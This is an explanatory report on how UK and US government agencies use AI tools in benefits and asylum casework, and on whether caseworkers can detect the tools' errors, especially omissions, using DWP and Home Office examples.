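# Can government agencies still check the AI they use in casework?

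## What caseworkers do and what it takes to check an AI output

Casework is the handling of individual claims or applications by a government agency. An official, the caseworker, gathers evidence, applies rules and decides whether a person receives, for instance, a disability benefit, an unemployment payment, a visa or asylum. Some agencies call caseworkers adjudicators, claims processors or decision-makers. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026), a study of unemployment claims in Colorado, reports that US agencies decide more cases each year than all the federal courts combined.

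Since 2024, agencies have begun to use language models in casework. A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that can classify, summarise or write text. Officials usually say that a human remains responsible for every decision. This protects people only if the human can find the program's errors, and how hard that is depends on which step of casework the program is used for.

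### One claim, from the first letter to the appeal

Suppose a warehouse worker in Colorado leaves a night-shift job and claims unemployment insurance, following the procedure that Magesh and colleagues describe. She submits a claim that explains how and why the job ended, and later mails a letter with more detail. Somebody has to open that letter, work out what it concerns and send it to the right desk. Sorting by urgency or subject before anyone acts on the content is called triage, and agencies can use AI for it. The UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), for example, has a *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* that processes about 25,000 scanned letters and documents a day.

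Next an adjudicator checks whether the worker earned enough in the relevant period and whether she lost the job through no fault of her own. The agency also notifies the employer, who may dispute the claim. In this case the employer says he dismissed her for falling asleep on shift, while she wrote that she quit and mentioned in passing that the shift was understaffed and unsafe. An undisputed layoff would need little or no further inquiry, but here the adjudicator has to write questions to one or both sides, and the exchange can take weeks. Many Colorado adjudicators keep private banks of questions, some in spreadsheets, that they copy and adapt. Magesh and colleagues built a tool for this step and tried it on past claims. One language model lists possible topics for follow-up, such as the accusation of sleeping on shift. The adjudicator chooses among them and may add instructions. A second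 model then drafts questions, which the adjudicator edits, deletes or adds to.

By this stage the claim has a file, which can be long in disability and asylum cases. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) says evidence gathering is usually the longest step in a disability claim. According to the Maine Bureau of Veterans' Services, one VA official collects the evidence and another reviews all of it and decides the claim. The second official therefore depends on the first one's judgment of what was missing. A language model can answer typed questions by searching such a file or the policy guidance that applies to it. It can also summarize the file, as the UK Home Office's tool does with asylum interviews.

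The adjudicator then decides the claim. Social Security Scotland's *Principles of Decision Making for Adult Disability Payment* describes a determination as a series of smaller decisions, each a finding of fact or a conclusion of law. In the Colorado example, whether the shift was short of staff is a finding of fact, and whether that gave the worker a good enough reason to leave is a conclusion of law. The adjudicator writes up both with reasons, and a language model can produce the first draft. Social Security Scotland's general *Principles of decision making* treats a decision as unreasonable if the reasoning shows a misunderstanding of the rules, even where a correct reading would have led to the same result. Whoever signs a drafted decision therefore has to check the reasoning as well as the outcome.

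The worker or the employer can appeal, and an administrative law judge then holds a hearing. Specialist quality assurance teams also review a random sample of decisions each quarter to measure how many were wrong. Both safeguards apply only after the agency has made its decision.

### Tools that label and tools that write

A tool that classifies picks from a fixed list of labels. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* tool flags online messages from benefit claimants that may indicate a risk of harm. According to its transparency record (the form in which UK government bodies publish details of an algorithmic tool), the program searches each message for certain words and phrases, multiplies the matches by weights and flags the message if the result passes a threshold. The method is logistic regression, which is much older than language models. In its textbook form:

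$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n)}}$$

Here $x_i$ marks whether phrase $i$ appears, $w_i$ is a weight that the program derives from past messages, $b$ is a constant and $p$ is the estimated probability that the message is urgent. DWP considered large language models for this but was not using them as of October 2025.

The official description of a tool can mislead on this point. DWP's record for its letter scanner refers to training with a "Large Language Model", but the model it lists is BART, an older Facebook model used here to assign themes to letters. It turns each theme into a statement (for example, that the letter concerns a change of address) and computes whether the text implies that statement. BART is a language model under a broad definition, but it writes nothing about the claimant. Other systems that agencies and critics discuss as AI need no machine learning.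 The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, includes programs that follow predefined rules in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). One of its cases is Robodebt, the Australian scheme of 2016 to 2019 that compared tax records with the income welfare recipients had reported and sent debt notices based on the difference.

To summarize a case file, a generative AI model takes the file and an instruction as input, calculates which words or parts of words are likely to come next, adds one, and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the summary is complete. The probabilities depend on both the file and patterns in the large body of text used to train the model. This procedure does not check the finished summary against the file, although developers can add that check as a separate step.

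So where the source is vague, a typical detail may be more probable than a gap, and the model inserts a date or a motive that nobody gave. A summary must also leave out most of its source. Which details the model keeps depends heavily on what summaries of such documents usually contain, but the caseworker needs whatever matters under the rules in this one case. The warehouse worker's remark about staffing, half a sentence in a long account, could easily be left out. In *AI in Asylum Decisions*, the British digital rights campaign Open Rights Group objects that the Home Office's tools can filter out facts that bear on the decision because they generate text instead of retrieving it.

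Caseworkers can't spot false sentences by their style, because an AI system generates true and false sentences by the same procedure and words them with the same confidence. The difficulty of a task is not a very good guide to where the errors are either. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities of leading systems as "jagged", meaning that a system may do well on hard tasks and fail on simpler ones. A caseworker who concentrates on the complicated parts of a summary may therefore miss a mistake in an easy part.

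### Verification and the human in the loop

Verifying an AI output means comparing it with the source material and the rules closely enough to find its errors. A human is in the loop when a person must act before the output takes effect. A caseworker can be in the loop without verifying anything, for example by glancing at a summary and clicking to accept it. An auditor who compares last month's summaries with the transcripts is verifying them outside the loop, because they have already taken effect.

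Officials tend to cite the "Human in the Loop" principle. Alex Norris, a Home Office minister, told Parliament in April 2026 that this principle makes it impossible for decision-makers to use the asylum summariser to decide a claim, and that they must read all the evidence specific to the claim (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*, 2026). Only the requirement to read the evidence makes it possible for them to check the summariser's output.

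*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four things a person needs to reduce the risks of an AI system: causal power (the ability to change what happens), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control (including the ability to keep paying attention) and fitting intentions (a wish to prevent the harm). Its examples range from factory robots to university admissions. For casework, it is more practical to list what an agency can supply or withhold: knowledge of the rules, access to the source, time, and authority to overrule.

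Learning the rules takes a long time. Colorado's code on labour and employment runs to nearly 400,000 words, and Magesh and colleagues cite a Californian adjudicator who still called himself "the new guy" after 17 years. A checker who doesn't know the rules could read the worker's remark about staffing and not see that it might decide the claim. Magesh and colleagues hoped that drafted questions would particularly help less experienced adjudicators, who are also the least likely to notice that a question is missing.

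Access to the source means access to the letter, recording or medical record itself, not a second summary. DWP's letter scanner, for instance, supplies a reference that staff can use to call up the scanned original. The person checking also has to know that the original exists, have permission to open it and be able to read it. None of this is certain when one official assembles the file and another decides the case.

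In its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), the EDPS suggests a maximum workload for each shift and no other duties during oversight. Giving caseworkers enough time is the condition that conflicts most with the reason for buying the tool. They can't know what a summary leaves out unless they read the whole file, and then the summary saves them little reading. Pressure from managers can lead them to skip the check. Australian staff were formally responsible for reviewing Robodebt notices and had the knowledge and, on paper, the power to stop them, but performance targets rewarded volume, and many staff processed the notices without proper review.

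Caseworkers can also have formal authority that they are discouraged or prohibited from using. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used a program that sorted job seekers into three categories of support, and client advisers could in principle change the category. The EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from higher up. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, asks in *Meaningful human involvement* whether a person has the authority, discretion and competence to alter a decision before it applies. Its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), adds that the person should take account of the data behind the decision in every case. A caseworker who is allowed to change any decision but has seen only the summary may not meet that standard.

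Employers often make individual staff responsible for checking AI output. DWP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Policy* requires staff to check the output's accuracy, reliability and credibility "to the best of their ability". That ability depends largely on the department, which sets their training, caseload and permissions.

### Errors on the page and errors missing from it

An output can contain a false or unsupported statement, which is an error of commission, or leave out something it should include, which is an error of omission. Both can occur at every step of the warehouse worker's claim, as these invented examples show.

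| AI output | Error of commission | Error of omission |
|---|---|---|
| Label on a letter | A "change of address" label on a complaint about unsafe work | No urgent flag on a letter that mentions self-harm |
| Search of the guidance | A rule that the guidance does not contain | No mention of an exception that covers her case |
| Summary of her account | A statement that she admitted sleeping on shift | No mention of short staffing |
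| Draft questions | A question that presumes a dismissal she denies | No question about staffing levels |
| Draft decision | A finding that no evidence supports | No finding on whether the shift was unsafe |

An error of commission is visible in the output. The checker may not recognise it as false on sight, but can look up the sentence in the file, and a tool that links each sentence to a page makes this quick. Such links do not help with an omission, because there is no sentence to link. The checker can find an omission only by going through the source with the rules in mind, which is most of the work that the summary was supposed to replace. The equivalent in triage is a false negative, a case that the tool should have flagged but did not. Staff who work from the list of flagged letters will not see it there.

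An omission can also carry through later steps. If nobody asks the worker about staffing, she may never give the details, and the file will contain only her half-sentence on the subject. A later summary could then reflect her answers accurately, and the draft decision could follow correctly from the summary. Someone who compared each output only with the document before it would approve them all. To find the gap, a checker has to go back to the original claim.

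### Checking skill and manual capacity

An agency that can check its AI tool may still be unable to work without it. Its manual capacity is the number of cases its current staff could handle correctly without the tool, for example during a long outage or after a court order to stop using it. That capacity depends on both the skill and the number of staff, and auditing the tool takes a very different number of people than doing its work by hand.

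An imaginary agency receives 500,000 claims a year, and an experienced caseworker there can decide 500 a year by hand. Without the AI tool, the agency would need 1,000 caseworkers. Measuring the tool's overall error rate takes only ten experts, who can rework a random sample of 5,000 claims from start to finish. If they find errors in 5% of the sample, the true rate for the whole caseload is very probably within about 0.6 percentage points of that. But if the tool failed, those ten could decide only one claim in a hundred. If the caseload doubled, the audit would need no more staff for the same precision, while replacing the tool would take 2,000 people. The audit also corrects only the claims in the sample, so an agency that promises to verify every output needs far more than ten checkers, though perhaps fewer than 1,000.

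The distinction affects what a test of staff can show. The EDPS checklist includes periodic tests of how operators decide without the system's support. These are a sensible way to find out whether individuals have kept their skill, but every remaining employee could pass even if the agency had cut its workforce by half.

Agencies can also run short of capacity when no AI is involved and staff have lost no skill. Magesh and colleagues report that the share of US unemployment payments arriving on time fell from 90% to 52% during the COVID-19 pandemic. Claims came in faster than staff and their ageing computer systems could handle them.

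## Sorting claimants' letters at the UK Department for Work and Pensions

Claimants write to DWP about everything from a new address to thoughts of suicide. The department has no automatic rule for routing letters that aren't on its own forms. *DWP AI*, the researcher Anna Dent's account of her freedom of information requests, explains that staff call this post whitemail because private individuals tend to use white envelopes and organisations brown ones. Lianne Anderton, delivery lead at the Garage, a unit where DWP staff and the consultancy Accenture build software together, put the volume at 8 million items a year in a presentation. With that much post, an urgent letter can easily sit behind thousands of routine ones.

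DWP told Dent that it introduced its letter scanner in 2023. The transparency record the department published in November 2025 remains the fullest public account of how the scanner works.

### From the envelope to the daily list

The scanner is really two tools that run one after the other. DWP describes this sequence:

1. The Digital Mail Unit scans the letter, and the system checks that it can process the file.
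2. Software converts the image into text, including any handwriting.
3. Software deletes personal data from the text.
4. The Vulnerability Scanner compares the text with eight themes, among them financial hardship, domestic abuse, and suicide and self-harm.
5. If the scanner finds a theme, it puts the letter's reference number and the theme on a daily list. An analytics team assesses the list and passes it to the staff who run the benefit concerned or to a specialist support team. They can call up the scanned original and decide whether to step in.
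6. If the scanner finds no theme, the second tool, Whitemail Insights, gives the letter one of nine labels, such as "change of address". Staff look at the label and forward the letter.

This arrangement makes flags fairly easy to verify. The list contains no personal details, so nobody can act on a flag without opening the letter, which takes a few minutes at most to read.

But errors can arise before the letter reaches either model. DWP says the handwriting software works with "high precision" but gives no error rate, and shaky handwriting may well be more common among people who are ill or in distress. DWP also says the deletion step removes names, addresses and legally protected characteristics. Disability is a protected characteristic in UK law, yet an earlier DWP presentation shows the scanner reporting "Disabilities" as a topic in a sample letter. Either the software deletes less than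 DWP claims, or the scanner loses some of the words it needs.

### A classifier under another name

Both tools use a version of BART called bart-large-mnli. Its developers trained it on pairs of sentences that people had labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. This lets the model judge whether a letter implies a statement such as "This letter is about financial hardship". The theme applies if the probability that the letter implies the statement is above a threshold the developers chose. Engineers call this zero-shot classification because nobody has to sort thousands of letters by theme before using the model.

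The original BART can also write text, but this version returns only scores. Anderton's slides nonetheless go further than the department's record and call the technology "Large Language Models (Gen AI)". The project does seem to have involved generative AI, since the sample letter in the earlier presentation, signed "Jane Doe", is labelled as the output of a generative model. For that letter, the scanner returned a list of topics, the word "yes" and a confidence of 91%.

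A manager who believes the scanner is generative AI might tell staff to look for invented statements about claimants. BART cannot invent statements here, but it can attach the wrong theme to a letter or attach none. The 91% score could also mislead staff. It measures how well the letter fits a sentence, based on patterns in the training pairs. Only a comparison with real letters would show whether nine in ten letters with that score come from vulnerable people.

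### How DWP tested the scanner

Before launch, the developers tested the tools on at least 15 synthetic documents per theme, some publicly available examples and two redacted letters from real claimants. They used the same material to adjust the wording of the themes and the thresholds, and made sure the model handled the test set "without failure". This is a reasonable way to get a tool running but a very weak measure of accuracy, because the developers had adjusted the model until it passed.

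Even a fresh test of that size could not have shown much. A tool that fails to flag one letter in ten on a given theme would still have about a 21% chance ($0.9^{15}$) of getting 15 out of 15 right. Synthetic letters are probably also easier than real ones. Someone inventing a letter about financial hardship is likely to mention money troubles directly, while a real claimant may write two pages about a missed appointment and add at the end that the heating has been off since January.

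After the launch, staff reviewed the model's outputs by hand every day, and the developers used the results to adjust the thresholds further. DWP reports that precision improved. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and the usual way to raise it is to set a higher threshold, which generally means that more urgent letters go unflagged. The matching measure for those is recall, the share of urgent letters that the tool flags:

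$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{urgent letters flagged}}{\text{all letters flagged}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{urgent letters flagged}}{\text{all urgent letters}}$$

DWP calculated the scanner's precision and recall during development but did not publish either figure. It also does not state whether the daily review included letters the scanner had not flagged. If the review covered only flagged letters, it could measure precision but not recall.

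Ministers have nonetheless expressed confidence in the tool. Mel Stride, work and pensions secretary in the government that left office in 2024, said the technology "massively outperforms human beings", the Big Issue reported. In February 2025 an MP asked what assessment the department had made of the tool's effectiveness. The minister Andrew Western gave no figures in his reply. He said that operational staff reviewed the flags and that the department had adopted the tool widely because of its "positive impact on customer experience", according to Parallel Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2025).

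### Urgent letters that never reach the list

An example with invented numbers shows why recall is so difficult to check. Of 25,000 letters that arrive in a day, 250 are urgent. The scanner flags 90% of the urgent ones, and half of all its flags are correct.

| | Urgent | Not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 225 | 225 | 450 |
| Not flagged | 25 | 24,525 | 24,550 |
| Total | 250 | 24,750 | 25,000 |

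The support team opens the 450 letters the scanner flagged and finds that half are urgent, so it learns the scanner's exact precision from its normal work. However skilled and careful the team is, it cannot learn from this list about the 25 urgent letters the scanner missed. If the scanner had flagged only half of all the urgent letters, with the same precision, the team would have opened 250 letters and again found that half were urgent, which would look like a quiet day.

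Somebody therefore has to read letters that the scanner did not flag. A random check of 1,000 of them will find about one urgent letter on average, and more than a third of such checks will find none. If the scanner missed twice as many urgent letters (50), the average would rise to two, but about 40% of checks would still find one or none. To estimate the number of missed letters to within about half of its true value, the department would need to read about 16,000 unflagged letters. At two minutes each, this would take more than 500 hours, which could be spread over several weeks.

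DWP's main answer is that the scanner supplements its existing casework processes and, as its record states, replaces no existing service. Staff are supposed to assess every document case by case, whatever its label, so an urgent letter that the scanner fails to flag should still reach a caseworker, but later. For someone with no money for food, that delay alone may cause the harm, and DWP does not publish how long unflagged letters wait. DWP also lists less time spent on manual sorting as a benefit of the tools, but if it cuts much of that work, it can't also rely on it to catch the letters the scanner misses.

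The safeguard also depends on there being enough caseworkers. In November 2026, Disability News Service's *Union report exposes how staffing crisis at DWP is harming ‘vulnerable’ claimants* linked understaffing to inappropriate sanctions and poor support. The complaint is about the department's service in general and isn't evidence of a backlog of post, but understaffed teams would have to find the unflagged letters. For claimants whom DWP does identify, Civil Service World's *DWP creates new safeguarding team following MPs concerns* reports a new team and more staff training. MPs on the Work and Pensions Committee had also asked for a legal duty to safeguard vulnerable claimants, but the government said only that it "remains open" to the idea.

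DWP's record is inconsistent on training for the scanner itself. DWP says that the daily list goes to "trained staff" but enters "N/A" under required training. It may mean that staff need no special training to read a letter, which is reasonable for flagged letters. But staff do need to know that a "change of address" label doesn't rule out a crisis on the second page, and that the absence of a flag is weak evidence that a claimant is safe. DWP also states that it identified no key risk at any stage, although a missed letter is an obvious risk of any triage tool.

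### Urgent messages in Universal Credit accounts

DWP has been more open about a similar tool for online messages. People who claim Universal Credit, the main UK benefit for working-age people on low incomes, can write to their case managers in an online journal. Specialist staff used to flag urgent messages by hand, which took over 24 hours. The *Urgent Journal Messages* tool replaced that process and now handles about 2 million messages a month, highlighting the urgent ones in red on the case manager's screen. In January 2025, the department's most senior official promised MPs that it would use technology to identify serious risks of harm, and PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025) links the tool to that promise.

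DWP does publish accuracy figures for this tool. In 2024 its precision was 15.3% and its recall 79.7%. For every 100 urgent messages, it flagged about 80 and missed about 20, and it also flagged roughly 440 that were not urgent. Case managers therefore open six or seven flagged messages for each urgent one they find. That is a sensible trade-off if a false alarm takes a minute to check and a missed message could lead to a death, although staff who see mostly false alarms may begin to take the flags less seriously.

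The recall figure is probably too high, for a reason DWP itself gives. The developers trained and tested the model on 53,635 messages that staff had marked as urgent and about 5.4 million others. Under the old process, staff had flagged only messages that contained particular keywords, so an urgent message without any of those words counts as not urgent in the data. A message such as "I can't see the point of any of this any more" might contain none of them. The test counts the model as correct when it ignores such a message and records a false alarm when it flags one, so the true precision may be somewhat better than 15.3%. DWP also warns that unusual spelling can cause errors, which could affect people with dyslexia or little English more than others.

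Case managers still review all the other messages, and they can add a flag that the tool missed or remove one that it got wrong. The department can use these corrections to retrain the model. The corrections also give it a running list of false negatives, provided that case managers add flags even to messages they have already dealt with. For whitemail, DWP mentions feedback from users but describes no such list. DWP is also clearer about training for the journal tool, which teaches every case manager how to respond to a message that suggests a risk of harm.

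### Matching medical conditions

DWP's *Employment and Support Allowance Online Medical Matching*, published in February 2025, covers a tool used on claims for Employment and Support Allowance, a benefit for people whose disability or illness limits how much they can work. Claimants describe their condition in their own words, and the tool finds the nearest entry in the department's list of recognised conditions. An automated system registers the claim under that entry's code, and a caseworker then reviews and decides it.

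From July 2020 the tool compared spellings. DWP confirms that only 35% of its matches were correct, and caseworkers had to correct the rest. In examples from Anderton's slides, it matched complex post-traumatic stress disorder to coma and a torn shoulder tendon to termination of pregnancy. The replacement converts each phrase into 384 numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings have similar numbers, and picks the closest match from the list of conditions. It is a small model that compares sentences and does not generate text, though DWP calls it a large language model too.

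The new version was right on 87% of 360 real entries, and DWP gives a later monthly average of 91.4%. *How Labour Is Using Biased AI to Determine Benefit Claims*, from the left-wing outlet Novara Media, objects that 360 cases are too few for a tool that has processed 780,000. The sample size is a minor problem, because if the entries were a random selection, the true figure would very probably be between 83% and 91%. But the department collected them in a few hours, so they may not be typical. It had also agreed to check a further sample of live matches after the launch, but that check was "still outstanding" because the operational teams seemed content with the accuracy.

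DWP does not explain how it calculates the 91.4%. The figure may measure how often caseworkers leave the code unchanged. If so, a wrong code that a caseworker accepts without looking would count as a success, and the figure would rise as checking got worse.

Caseworkers are trained to check each match before accepting it, and an on-screen task prompts them to do so. Checking is in some ways harder than it was with the old tool, which matched "chronic fatigue" to kidney failure, an obvious mistake. The new tool matches it to "fatigue", which DWP presents as a correct result. But the department's list has a separate entry for chronic fatigue syndrome, and a claimant who types "chronic fatigue" may well have that condition. The caseworker has to read the medical evidence to find out, and nothing about the match suggests they need to.

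Staff checked the old tool's output and corrected most of the matches. The campaign group Big Brother Watch argues in *Unreliable AI usage by DWP* (2025) that without this human check the tool could have led to thousands of wrong refusals. Its stronger point is that DWP's own list of risks includes human review that is not meaningful. The department has not published how many wrong codes its staff overlook.

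### Dropped prototypes and the dispute over disclosure

DWP has also tried AI tools that generate text. In January 2025 The Independent reported, following the Guardian, that the department had dropped at least half a dozen AI prototypes, including two it had promoted in November 2024. Aigent summarised evidence for decision letters about Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit. A-cubed searched guidance and summarised it for work coaches, the staff who advise jobseekers.

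Dent also learned from her requests that DWP had first planned for A-cubed to use claimants' correspondence as well, but told staff not to enter any personal information during the trial at a few sites. DWP used lessons from A-cubed to develop another tool, DWP Ask. About Aigent she learned little except that the developers had trained it on redacted health data. Dent welcomes the decision to stop tools that do not perform, but DWP has not published the results, so outsiders can't tell whether Aigent's summaries were inaccurate, too slow to check or too expensive. Knowing the reason would help other agencies that want to summarise medical evidence. In October, the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, published *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers* (2026). It praised DWP's general approach and recommended that the department share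 lessons more consistently internally, including from projects it had abandoned.

Critics have had to use legal requests to get much of this information. UK government departments have had to publish transparency records since February 2024, and DWP's own security policy tells staff to log AI tools in them. DWP's first record, on the medical matching tool, appeared a year later. The department refused a January 2025 request for a list of the tools still to come.

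The ICO also enforces freedom of information law, and its *Decision notice* (2025) gives DWP's reasons for withholding the list. DWP said that it intended to publish the records anyway, that each one had to pass an internal review, that early release could mislead the public, and that the change of government had caused delays. It had no publication date. The ICO accepted that a department may plan its publications, but noted that the request was only for names and that some of the tools were already in use. In September 2025 it ordered DWP to release the list within 30 days. The records for the journal tool and the letter scanner appeared in October and November, about two years after the scanner came into use.

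Big Brother Watch complains in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* that DWP now withholds information it used to disclose. In *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*, the legal charity Public Law Project criticises the department for testing one of its Universal Credit models for fairness and reporting no immediate concerns without publishing the results.

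DWP's most recent defence concerns a model that selects Universal Credit claims for review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported in November 2026 that DWP wants to keep some of the model's criteria confidential to protect the benefit system, and that staff will always make the decisions. Secrecy has some justification there, because a fraudster who knew the criteria could avoid them. But it is hard to see how anyone could exploit knowing that the letter scanner flags, say, 80% of urgent letters. DWP has already published the equivalent figure for its journal messages. To calculate it for whitemail, DWP would first have to read a large sample of the letters that the scanner did not flag, and it has not said whether it has done so.

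## Summaries of asylum interviews at the UK Home Office

DWP staff can read a flagged letter in a few minutes. The transcript of an asylum interview can be 50 pages or longer, so checking a summary against it takes much longer. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, tested a language model on these transcripts in 2024 and put it into live use in April 2026.

To decide an asylum claim, a caseworker has to judge whether the claimant has a well-founded fear of persecution in their own country. According to *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion that the campaign group Open Rights Group commissioned from three barristers, the caseworker must examine both the claimant's account and information about the country they fled. The Home Office has one AI tool for each.

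### The summariser and the policy search

Asylum Case Summarisation turns an interview transcript into a short summary for the caseworker. Asylum Policy Search is a chat tool that answers a caseworker's question by finding and summarising relevant passages in the Home Office's own notes on conditions in particular countries. Those notes already summarise other sources, so the caseworker gets a summary of a summary, as Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) points out.

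The Home Office has said publicly only that it uses a "Large Language Model". Open Rights Group named the model as OpenAI's GPT-4 in January 2026 and as OpenAI's GPT-4o in its June briefing. If the Home Office changed models after the pilot, the pilot's accuracy figures describe a different system from the one caseworkers now use. The group also warns that Microsoft, which hosts the model, regularly replaces versions. The Home Office says the summariser does not learn from its users, but that does not rule out a change of model or version.

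### What the 2024 pilots measured

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers both pilots. Some caseworkers used a tool and others worked as before, and both groups logged their cases.

| | Summariser | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Period in 2024 | May to June, September to October | October to December |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
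| Caseworkers without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Survey responses | 26 (43%), then 6 (13%) | 39 (78%) |
| Interviews afterwards | 11 | 10 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

The 23 minutes saved were 32% of the time that caseworkers without the summariser needed to review a transcript, so they must have taken about 72 minutes and those with the summary about 49. The Home Office did not find out what the second group did differently. These caseworkers may have read the whole transcript faster because they already knew the outline of the story, or they may have skipped parts. The policy search saved about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 when the caseworker wrote the decision.

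Both figures rely on staff's own records of their work, and staff with a new tool knew it was supposed to save time. The Home Office also chose offices that were available, so they may not be typical. The summariser pilot had a comparison group of only 15, so a few unusually slow or fast readers could have shifted the average.

The survey on the summariser is weaker still. It has only 26 respondents, all from the first round, as the Home Office discarded the second because only six people answered. Of the 26, 77% said the summary helped them understand the case quickly and 65% would continue to use the tool, but only 42% thought the summary gave the right amount of information. About six people (23%) were not fully confident in the summaries.

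Caseworkers who tried the policy search were more confident that its answers were accurate: 79% said they were and 5%, or two people, said they were not. They reported that it gave enough information and references for 82% of their questions. But only 54% wanted to keep using it, and some saw no advantage over searching the country notes directly. The barristers object that the Home Office measured users' confidence in this tool but not its errors. Users can be confident in an answer without knowing that it leaves out a relevant paragraph.

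### The specialists who removed 9% of the summaries

In the pilot, technical specialists, who also assess their colleagues' interviews and decisions, reviewed every summary for accuracy before it could go to caseworkers. They judged 9% to be inaccurate or incomplete. The Home Office withdrew these summaries, and caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way.

All the other results of this pilot, including the time saved and the quality of decisions, therefore apply to summaries that a specialist had already approved. The six or so people who lacked full confidence in the summaries had seen only the approved 91%. The Home Office doesn't say how long the specialists spent on their reviews, and that time would reduce the net saving.

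The department has also not explained what it counted as inaccurate. The barristers point out that nobody outside the department can tell whether the model invented facts or merely summarised badly. The difference matters for checking summaries, because a caseworker is much more likely to notice an invented date than a missing detail.

The summaries also had no references to the transcript, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot technically simple. Anyone who doubted a sentence had to search the transcript for the passage behind it, and some caseworkers said the summaries saved them little time as a result. The Home Office said the designers could reconsider this choice, and recommended that the limitations it had found be fixed before a full rollout.

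In March 2026, the barristers, working from public information, still listed the lack of references to the transcript as a failure of the safeguards. The minister Alex Norris did not mention references when he announced the start of live use a month later. References would help caseworkers check the contents of a summary but not find omissions.

### What the decision checks and interviews could show

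The Home Office spot-checked a small sample of decisions (a "dip-sample") from both groups in each pilot. Reviewers used Calibre, the department's system for recording quality checks, and upheld a similar share of decisions in both groups. They attributed none of the faults they found to the summariser. The department concluded that the tools had neither improved nor harmed decisions.

That conclusion is stronger than a sample of this size allows. The Home Office does not give the number of decisions reviewed, but there can't have been many more than the 334 and 95 cases logged in the summariser pilot. John Tuckett, the independent chief inspector of borders and immigration, reports in *An inspection of asylum casework* (2026) that reviewers rated 7% of sampled decisions both unsatisfactory and wrong in the year to March 2025. If the summariser had raised that share from 7% to 12%, the reviewers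 could not have distinguished the increase from chance, even by checking every logged case. A dip-sample would miss even larger differences.

Calibre's scores are also an uncertain measure. Each decision is scored from 1 to 5, and only a 1 or 2 counts as satisfactory. For the year to October 2025, Tuckett's inspectors calculated that 54% of decisions were satisfactory, while the Home Office calculated 62%, and the two could not reconcile their figures. Both are well below the 75% target. When reviewers find faults in so many decisions, the effect of one tool is hard to isolate.

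Reviewers may also be unable to identify the cause of a fault. If a decision ignores a claimant's mention of an arrest, the caseworker may have missed it in the transcript or relied on a summary that omitted it. The decision would look the same either way, so the reviewer would have to compare it with both the transcript and the summary to find the cause. The Home Office does not state that its reviewers did this.

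The department interviewed users to check for over-reliance. None of the 11 people interviewed about the summariser thought it had influenced their decisions or could do so, because it did not replace any stage of the process. Interviews can show that staff know the rules and feel in control, but a caseworker who missed a fact because the summary left it out wouldn't know, and might report in good faith that the summary had no influence. The answers are also hard to reconcile with a 32% time saving, since the summary must have changed how people read the transcript.

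Even if users could judge their own reliance on the summaries perfectly, 11 people would be too few to rule out a common problem. If one user in ten relied too heavily on the summaries, a random group of 11 would include none of them about 31% of the time ($0.9^{11}$). Experiments that put known errors into AI outputs are a better test, because researchers can count how many errors staff find.

### The move to live use

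The policy search reached every asylum caseworker in July 2025. The summariser's start date is less clear. The Home Office first planned to roll it out in January 2026, but on 24 March Norris told Parliament that it was still "awaiting operationalisation", according to Parallel Parliament. He also said the department was working on an assistant to help caseworkers write letters. In an answer on 20 April, published by the same site, he described both tools as "in use" but added that the summariser had not yet been rolled out. In his answer of 28 April, the latest official statement, he said it had become operational on 27 April.

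By then, MPs had started to ask about the checks. One asked how the department would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers, as technical specialists had done in the pilot. In his reply, recorded by Parallel Parliament, Norris cited the rule that caseworkers must read all the evidence, and regular quality checks on interviews and decisions, which include a question about whether the caseworker considered all the documents submitted. He did not mention any review of summaries before use. He added that the department was still setting out its arrangements for feedback and evaluation, although the tool was already live.

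The department has been clearer about the policy search. Its experts and the team responsible for the country notes continue to test the tool, and caseworkers can report errors to a dedicated inbox. Norris told Parliament on 13 April that staff had received "comprehensive training" on the tool before its launch, as Parallel Parliament records, and that all department staff had to complete a general course called "AI for all" in 2025. There was no standard operating procedure for the tool. Open Rights Group calls the training inadequate because Norris gave no details of the general course, though its briefing does not mention the training on the tool itself. His answer did not mention equivalent training for the summariser, which was not yet in use.

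When another MP asked for error rates in April, Norris repeated the pilot's figures of 9% and 23%. Open Rights Group, which is outside the department, has published more recent figures. Its *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026 after a six-month investigation, reports that subject experts checked 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July. The group says these checks found higher error rates than the pilot did. It also says the summaries have no quality assurance. Since experts did check a few, this presumably means that no one routinely checks a summary before a caseworker uses it.

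Illingworth (2026) reports in a newsletter article, *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, that the department checked 203 summaries and 45 (22%) failed. If the 203 were selected at random, the true failure rate would very probably lie between 17% and 28%, about two to three times the pilot's 9%.

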